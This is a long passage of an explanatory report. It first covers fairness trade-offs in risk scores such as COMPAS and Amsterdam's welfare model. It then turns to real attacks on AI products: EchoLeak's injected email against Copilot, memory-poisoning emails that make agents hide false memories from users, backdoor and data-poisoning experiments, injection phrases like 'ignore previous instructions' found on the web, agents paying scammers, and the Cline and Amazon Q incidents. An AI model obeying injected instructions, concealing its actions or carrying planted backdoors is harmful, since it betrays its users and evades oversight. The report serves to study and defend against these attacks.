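*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result that does not require a cutoff. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, no score can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for people who do not reoffend.

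A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, with scores running from 0 to 1. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

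In Broward County the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose COMPAS had the same predictive value for White defendants as for Black defendants and missed the same share of reoffenders. The formula would still give a false positive rate of 27% for White defendants and 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found would therefore have appeared in any calibrated score of similar accuracy.

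So both sides had their numbers right, and Northpointe could not have fixed the problem with different software of the same accuracy. Replacing the software with people would not have avoided it either, because the theorem also covers human judgments of risk. Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. If 90% of flags in the example were right instead of 60%, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3%.

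The mathematics does not determine which standard to relax. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", calculated how the gap affects people when those flagged as high-risk receive a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, then at the COMPAS rates Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about six more days in jail than White ones, on average. This example is hypothetical, because ProPublica compared scores with arrests, not with judges' decisions. The formula does suggest that attaching a smaller penalty to a flag would reduce the disparity without changing the score.

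When a high score brings help, as in the hospital programme, the people the system misses have the most to lose, while a false positive mainly wastes a place. An agency might reasonably prefer equal false negative rates in such a programme and equal false positive rates in a jail. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommended neither standard.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to make this choice in advance. Its welfare department wanted a model to pick out benefit applications that deserved investigation. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had already shown that false accusations of fraud can harm families. The city gave its code, documents and test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its findings in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

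The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that none was sex or ethnic background, and that the city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find a problem in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

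Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city tested fairness by comparing the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because calculating it does not require knowing the truth about applicants whom nobody investigated.

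The model failed the test, wrongly flagging people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the result depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
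| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who deserved no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row reverses the others, with a flag on a Dutch applicant more likely to be a mistake than a flag on a non-Dutch one. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, the measures could not all agree.

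The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But among applicants who deserved no investigation, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap grew.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the bias the city had set out to remove. It mostly increased the number of investigations, and the share that found something barely changed from what caseworkers had achieved without it. The city abandoned the project in November 2023.

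Lighthouse could explain only part of this. More than half of the past cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such a sample will flag too many applications. This explains the excess flags, which the city could have reduced by raising the threshold, but not why the bias changed direction. Some of the reversal may be chance, since three months of applications in one city include fairly few people from each group.

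The caseworkers had biases of their own. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. During the pilot the model replaced them completely, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Such comparisons matter because a biased system can still be an improvement. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that in unpublished comparisons from health, criminal justice and education, the machine-learning systems were biased but less so than the people.

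Amsterdam's earlier test used real applicants and real investigators but did not predict what the model would do a year or two later. An outcome study describes one version of a system, at one threshold, during one period.

### When the record is skewed

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 240 of the reoffenders in one group and only 160 in the other. A model trained on arrests will estimate an average risk of 24% for the first group and 16% for the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Researchers who check the model against arrests will find it calibrated.

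Optum's algorithm looked fair for the same reason when the researchers checked it against costs. They could also check it against patients' health because the hospital kept diagnoses and laboratory results. Even diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so the study may have understated how ill some patients were. The Broward County records contained nothing comparable. They show arrests and charges, so researchers cannot use them to determine how much of the difference between 51% and 39% came from behaviour and how much from policing. This leaves a major question in the COMPAS dispute unanswered, because the conflict between the two standards depends on that difference. In Amsterdam, the outcome was an investigator's opinion, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

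An agency that has a second measure may not need much data to check its target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could show that cost was a worse target than illness using the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

A decision can also change the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. A jailed defendant has little chance to commit a new crime outside, so ProPublica excluded time in jail from part of its analysis. The programme may keep a patient healthier, which would make an accurate score look too high. Obermeyer and colleagues ran extra checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

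### Who gets to see the records

Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be determined after it has happened. If so, the people who hold the records control most of the evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues relied on a hospital's cooperation, and ProPublica relied on an unusually strong open-records law. *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that Lighthouse Reports usually waited months or years for such material, but that Amsterdam was an exception because it was confident its model was fair. In Rotterdam, officials accidentally sent reporters key information about a similar model, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

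European data protection law prevented even Amsterdam from sharing individual records. The city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals, so the reporters had to trust its numbers. When the city reran some of its earlier analyses, the results did not match exactly, but the differences did not change the overall picture.

The systems that outsiders have examined are therefore not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such biases are. Agencies and hospitals could do the same analysis on their own records, which they already hold, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have not agreed on a numerical method for routinely checking models in use. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency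 confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

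## Attacks by researchers on working products

Much of the evidence about attacks on working products comes from researchers who attack a product themselves, usually tell its maker, and then publish the results. Hospital and court records can expose bias because they include later information about the people who were scored, but successful attacks rarely leave such records because attackers try to go unnoticed.

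An attack on a product must get past more obstacles than one in a laboratory. A laboratory attack succeeds when the model gives the wrong answer, but in a product, filters may stop the input before it reaches the model, and other checks may catch the wrong answer afterwards. Researchers often can't see the model or find out why an attempt failed. Practitioners had accused academics of ignoring these obstacles.

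Someone with enough time can work out how to beat each of a product's safeguards separately and then combine the methods. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four, but combined methods can succeed more often than that.

### The file classifier in Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. A quick check looks for known malware. Other software then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for malicious PDFs. Magika, a neural network that Google built to recognise file types, does part of this sorting.

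In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tried to get malware through by fooling Magika, the model that identifies file types, instead of the malware scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the PDF can be sent to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs.

Google had published Magika, so the researchers, like anyone else, could get the model's weights. They guessed that Gmail was running the same version and confirmed it by sending test files. Few practitioners in the survey described earlier gave outsiders this much access.

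Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Changing five of those bytes made it misidentify about 90% of a sample of 1,130 files, though some of the altered files might no longer have opened. The researchers then altered files in seven common formats, changing only parts that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. They fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes, and every time when they changed enough bytes.

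The 90% applies to Magika alone. The researchers describe one successful delivery through the whole pipeline, made with the Gmail team's permission. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it and sent it to a second account of their own. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The file still opened correctly on a computer running Ubuntu, but other systems might not recognize its type, and some recipients would be suspicious. The attack was possible in the real product, but one delivery is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

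The researchers next looked for a defence that would be practical for Gmail to run. The simplest was to retrain Magika and keep the new weights private. This cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by training several imitation models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Training Magika on altered files helped against small changes but lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% in the strongest version.

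Google adopted a different defence, which scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the network to learn from, but makes it much harder for someone without the key to build a useful imitation of the network. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who trained 512 imitation models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

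With the defence, the attack had to change about four times as many bytes and succeeded less than a quarter as often. As the researchers acknowledge, the number of bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so a malware author can change 1,000 of them almost as easily as ten. The need to train hundreds of models is probably a bigger deterrent. Attackers can still do better by testing many files directly on Gmail than by relying on imitations, so the defence works best if Gmail also limits such testing. The researchers wanted only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the pipeline.

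### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from a business using Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email told Copilot to put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer. When the answer appeared, the employee's software contacted that address to load a picture, which sent the details to the attacker. Anything that Copilot had gathered to answer the question could have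 leaked.

Aim Security had to get past several safeguards, and no single gap in them would have been enough. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions did not flag an email worded like an ordinary business request. A filter removed links to outside sites, but not links written in one particular format. The software also blocked images from unapproved sites, so Aim Security routed the attack through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

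Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. In a June advisory, it rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to act, according to SecurityWeek. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip such links and pictures from incoming messages, and options to keep outside email from Copilot. These measures block the attack's route but do not teach the model to tell instructions from data.

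Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production AI system. The only people known to have used it are the researchers who reported it, so it was a demonstration on a working product and not a real theft. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, includes a US government entry that lists exploitation as "none". But victims would have had little to report, because the email told Copilot not to mention it and the most an employee would have noticed was a picture that failed to load.

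### The findings of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covered four pieces of research from July. Only two were attacks on agents. In the third, researchers poisoned a model themselves, and the fourth was an audit of the software that connects chatbots to other services.

The first attack was on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension could forge a click to start one of nine preset tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw.

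The attack needs an extension that can already run code on Claude's website, although The Next Web's account suggests that any extension could carry it out quietly. By default, the user also has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" did not have this protection. The attacker could not choose Claude's instructions. The Hacker News describes Claude reading the accounts but does not describe the attacker receiving what it read.

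Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the flaw was still there on 14 July, eight releases later. Neither publication mentions any victims. The flaw was in the extension, which accepted a forged click, so changing the model would not have helped, even if the new model resisted every injected instruction.

The second attack used email to plant false memories in personal agents. Agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write emails that would get an agent to save a false fact or preference. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it. An agent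 that saved false financial or medical information could mislead its user long after reading the email.

The attacker sent one email per case and got no feedback from the target. The table gives success rates on 56 cases that the researchers had kept out of training. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in the background tests and at the user's request in the others.

| Model | Best hand-written attack, background | Trained attack, background | Trained attack, user asks agent to check email | Same, but user also asks what the agent did |
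|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

Testing only the hand-written attacks would have made GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 look safe. Asking the agent to list its actions was a surprisingly good defence for a free one, but it mostly exposed the attack instead of preventing it. GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the answer and correct the agent's notes. This defence also can't help when the agent checks email while the user is away.

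Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases when the user asked it to check email, but the full attack succeeded in only 21.4%. The model tended to display its reasoning, which revealed the attack. Agents that work silently are more pleasant to use, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they also make such attacks harder to notice.

These tests used real agent software, but with made-up users and a local mail server that had no spam filter. The Next Web also describes a test with an inbox connected through Google sign-in, in which the emails passed normal spam filters and the agent saved the attacker's instructions more than half the time. But Zhang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they ran all their experiments in isolated environments. They promised to notify the developers before publication. No single patch is likely to be enough, because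 the attack worked on six models and three agent programs. No one is known to have used it on a real person.

The security company PromptArmor audited 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 of them changed in six weeks. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. PromptArmor did not attack anyone, but its results suggest that a security test can go out of date within weeks.

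According to The Next Web, connectors give an agent what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send information to outsiders. Copilot had all three when Aim Security attacked it. Removing any one would have stopped the theft, though a work assistant that can't read email or internal files is much less useful.

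Other products had similar problems that summer. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest from an AI security company, describes how hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, change its own settings and start a program under the attacker's control. Amazon has fixed the flaw. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat security conference in August that an email, calendar invitation or link could make five AI browsers act against their users. The five included products from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the demonstration on Claude in Chrome, the user asked only for a summary of an inbox. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the attack then sent out the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their Google Drive.

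### What a success rate measures

Competitions give a better idea than single demonstrations of how often attacks work, because many people attack the same models under the same rules. In 2025, Gray Swan AI organised a competition, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants attacked 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average and that every model failed at least once in each category. In the later competition with 271,000 attempts, about 3% succeeded. The models had probably improved, but the tasks and rules were different too.

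Whether a low success rate per attempt gives any protection from a persistent attacker depends on how evenly successful attacks are spread across situations. Suppose testers attack two products in 100 situations each, and 5% of attempts succeed against each product. With Product A, 5% of attempts succeed in every situation. With Product B, no attempts succeed in 90 of the situations, but half succeed in the other ten. The table gives the share of situations in which an attacker succeeds at least once.

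| | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Product B | 5% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker with a particular target and plenty of time would much prefer product A. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 users, with the emails spread evenly over the situations, can expect about 500 successes against either product. The success rate per attempt is therefore the right measure for mass attacks, while a company worried about a determined spy needs the success rate over many attempts.

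The models in the 2025 competition behaved more like product A. On a benchmark drawn from the competition, a single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a 20% success rate per attempt would mean an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. The older Anthropic model whose results over 100 attempts appeared earlier was between the two products.

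Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, given earlier, are much lower. Even the best result, no successes in 129 browser tests, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (three divided by 129). The figures also depend on which attacks the testers knew. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written emails never worked on GPT-5.4, but their trained model succeeded against it in 49 of 56 cases. A low rate in a developer's tests is good evidence that a model resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists new ones.

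### Better defences without a final fix

Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google uses several kinds of defence in products such as Gmail and Docs. Fixed rules can clean up links, limit which tools the model may use in sequence, or require the user to confirm an action. Google can change these rules quickly when it learns of a new attack. It also generates variations on known attacks and uses them to retrain its detection software and the Gemini model.

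Google tests whether a change helps by simulating attacks on its products with and without the change. Gavish reports, without giving figures, that training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions and has reduced the success rate of attacks.

The claim of improvement is plausible because independent tests also found improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the hand-written memory attacks, some of which had worked on Sonnet 4.5. It improved much less against the trained attack (71.4% against 80.4% in the background tests). Extra layers of defense do not always help much. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that inspects incoming emails, and it missed about 92% of their attack emails. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's software.

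Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected the idea of a browser extension that acts for its user to prove "fatally flawed", but credited Anthropic with devoting most of its launch announcement to the security risks. The attacks of summer 2026 support that pessimism about browser agents, while Anthropic's results for Opus 5 suggest that attackers are finding it harder to hijack the models themselves. Browser agents could stay vulnerable for a long time even if the models keep improving, since an attacker needs only one weak point and it may be in the software around the model. The fixed rules that Google describes matter because they can block a dangerous action even when the model has been fooled.

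### Poisoning a model during training

All these attacks happen after a model is in use. An attacker could also plant material on the web and wait for a developer to train on it. Many researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

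The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it did with 250, whatever the size of the model. The larger models were trained on more clean text, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. The share was 0.00016% for the largest model and about 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, for the smallest when it was trained on the standard amount of data.

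This was a laboratory result with a narrow effect. The researchers trained the models themselves and put the poisoned documents into the data, whereas a real attacker would have to get such documents past a developer's selection and filtering. The models had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and that training might weaken the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. It also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern found in this study holds for larger models.

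In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned a model that anyone can download by giving it extra training. According to The Next Web, ten bad examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole, even in response to requests it had not been trained on. The work took about an hour and cost less than £75. Larger models were easier to poison.

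Paxton-Fear's team controlled the training, so they did not have to sneak anything into another developer's data. A criminal who did the same would have to persuade people to download the model. That may not be very hard, since nearly half of the practitioners in the survey described earlier built on models from other organisations. David Kaplan of the security company Origin has built a poisoned model that steals data through an email tool without showing the user any sign of it. A company that adopted such a model could filter every incoming email and web page for hidden instructions and find none, because the attacker put the harmful behaviour in the weights.

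## What real attackers have been seen to do

Unlike researchers, criminals and pranksters mostly don't publish their attacks, so investigators have to look for traces such as hidden text on a web page, a tampered program or a chatbot that repeats propaganda. The web is the easiest place to start, because anyone can download a copy of a large part of it and search for instructions meant for AI.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

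Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They collected 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", partly by swapping synonyms into known examples. The search produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers, often judging matches in groups, separated passages that worked as instructions to a machine from those that only discussed such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched.

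Those pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample, since an operator can put the same line on every page of a site. To find more examples, the researchers used Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers, including ones that no public page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The extra cases help show what people write in injections, but not how common injections are, because the researchers searched both services only for pages that contained the phrases.

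| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detect AI agents | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

One injection can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, found on 2,722 pages, is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return a list of random numbers. Another 1,463 pages, all on two sites, contain a request for a story.

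Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an offensive aim, but much of it is probably defensive. Of the 2,042 sites, 1,864 have injections meant to disrupt models and 1,795 have injections meant to protect content or personal information, so at least 1,617 have both aims. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Contributors, such as people who post job advertisements, wrote 18%, and people leaving comments wrote only 2%, so very few of these cases fit the familiar picture of a stranger adding a command to someone else's page.

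Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but AI agents don't always comply. Text that makes a scraper return rubbish is a cruder way to keep it out. Others want to know whether they are dealing with a machine. A forum or job application form might contain a hidden instruction for any AI to include a certain word in its answer, and an answer containing that word shows that an AI was used.

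Attempts to do serious damage were much rarer. Besides the 13 injections meant to steal data, 157 contained instructions for the model to run a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database. Another 48 were meant to get a job candidate selected.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers. Most of these were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code or the headers a server sends with the page. Others used white text on a white background, tiny letters or overlapping elements. Hiding text isn't in itself a sign of malice, since a note for machines doesn't need to be visible.

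Many of the injections were also old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from real pages by asking 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

The rate depended heavily on the format in which the models received the page. It was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the plain text. Stripping a page down to text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. When the models received the page's full code, the rate across all 13 was 1.1%. With the server's raw response it was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, usually because the page was too long, so that figure makes the models look more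 resistant than they were.

Commercial models with private weights obeyed the injected instruction in 0.6% of trials and pointed it out in 25%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

These trials measured whether a model would write something other than a summary. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would send money or delete a file. In the sample, a one-off injection also counted as much as a template that appears on thousands of pages.

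### What a phrase search misses

The count of 15,387 is a minimum. A search for known English phrases misses instructions in other languages, in images or in wording the search doesn't cover. The archive contains no private email and leaves out most pages that require a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

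These gaps matter most for skilled attackers, who are hard to count if they have tested their wording against a filter. The EchoLeak email that got past Microsoft's filters looked like an ordinary business request, and a search for "ignore previous instructions" would not have found it. The measurement is therefore good evidence that crude injections are common enough to find and that most of them are fairly harmless, but it can't show how many careful ones exist.

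### What security companies report

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software searched for popular phrases, the Gemini model classified each passage as out of place or not, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts by site owners to deter AI agents. One of these owners lured agents to a page that streams text forever. Some owners only wanted AI summaries of their pages to include helpful context. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and one was clearly a site author's experiment. Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

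Injections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Each edition of the archive holds between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for differences in size.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. That is strong wording for a rate of eight pages per million. Even if the rate grew by 32% every three months, it would take more than four years to reach one page in a thousand.

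*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that attackers are already using the technique in earnest. Unit 42 disagrees with Google partly because it grades each injection by the harm that would follow if a model obeyed. A hidden instruction to delete a database counts as critical, even if no model with access to a database ever reads the page. In the company's data, the most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). One of the paper's twelve examples is an essay on a personal website with a hidden request to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

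In a more worrying example, a page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented comments, contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The scammers encoded some instructions, split others between separate parts of the page, and repeated the command in several languages, so a phrase search could have missed much of this. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in actual use.

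Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam aimed at coding agents. The scammers built a page that looks like documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords so that it appeared at the top of search results. Hidden text tells the agent it can clear an error by buying a $3 licence. Because of its search ranking, such a page may be the first thing an agent finds, even if pages like it are extremely rare on the web.

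Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, although Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts requested on the page, so they probably came from something else. Human visitors to the page can also see the payment options, and *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) notes that people fall for the scam too.

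Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler both sell protection against these attacks and promote it alongside their findings, so they gain if readers are worried. Google makes Gemini and has some interest in reassuring people, although it also expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. These interests are a reason to trust the companies' descriptions of particular pages more than words such as "weaponized", though they don't make the examples false. Adding the companies' cases together would also count some twice, since Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes.

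Criminals seem to be taking more interest in attacking AI agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to do so.

### From an attempt to a loss

An instruction on a web page does harm only if an agent reads it, the model obeys, and the agent can act without anyone stopping it. Suppose 10,000 agents read the page about the $3 licence, 2% of them can pay without asking anyone, and 15% of those obey, roughly the proportion of models that paid in Zscaler's test. The scammer collects 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.15 × $3 = $90. If half of the agents could pay without asking, the scammer would collect $2,250.

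Researchers can count the instructions by searching the web and measure how often models obey them in trials, but a real payment shows up only in the logs or bank statements of the person who ran the agent. That person may never notice, because $3 for a software licence looks like an ordinary expense. Still, the lack of known victims suggests that large, obvious losses from pages like these have been rare so far.

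In a few incidents, someone went further than putting a line of text on a page and got instructions for an AI into a product that people were using, though the model was not always the part that failed.

### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker planted code in an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant available as an editor extension. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that its build system had held an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it.

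The planted code was supposed to start the assistant on the user's computer and give it instructions, which Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes as commands to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The commands never reached the model. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, a syntax error by the attacker kept the code from calling the assistant.

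The attacker breached ordinary software without fooling a model, and the known consequence was an emergency update. Training the model to treat web pages and emails as untrusted would not have addressed this attack, because the instructions would have come from a program the user had installed and trusted.

### Cline

Cline is another coding assistant, and in its case a model was almost certainly fooled. In December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort the problem reports, called issues, that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Claude could run commands on the computer where it did this work. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explain how an attacker could get from there to a public release:

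1. The attacker posts an issue whose title tells Claude to install a certain package before continuing.
2. Claude installs it, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code fills a storage area that several of Cline's automated jobs share with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the code puts tampered ones in their place.
4. The job that builds Cline's nightly release loads the tampered files, which send the attacker the tokens that Cline uses to publish software.

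Only the first two steps involve AI. The rest is a known attack on build systems. It normally requires some access to the project, but here the attacker needed only a GitHub account.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, wrote several more times without getting a useful answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within half an hour. It then tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the open-source agent OpenClaw. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours.

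Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the attacker's deleted issue from an archive. The attacker had posted it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, apparently after finding the public copy of the project that Khan used for testing. Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, because the payload was harmless and there had been similar activity on another company's test project the day before.

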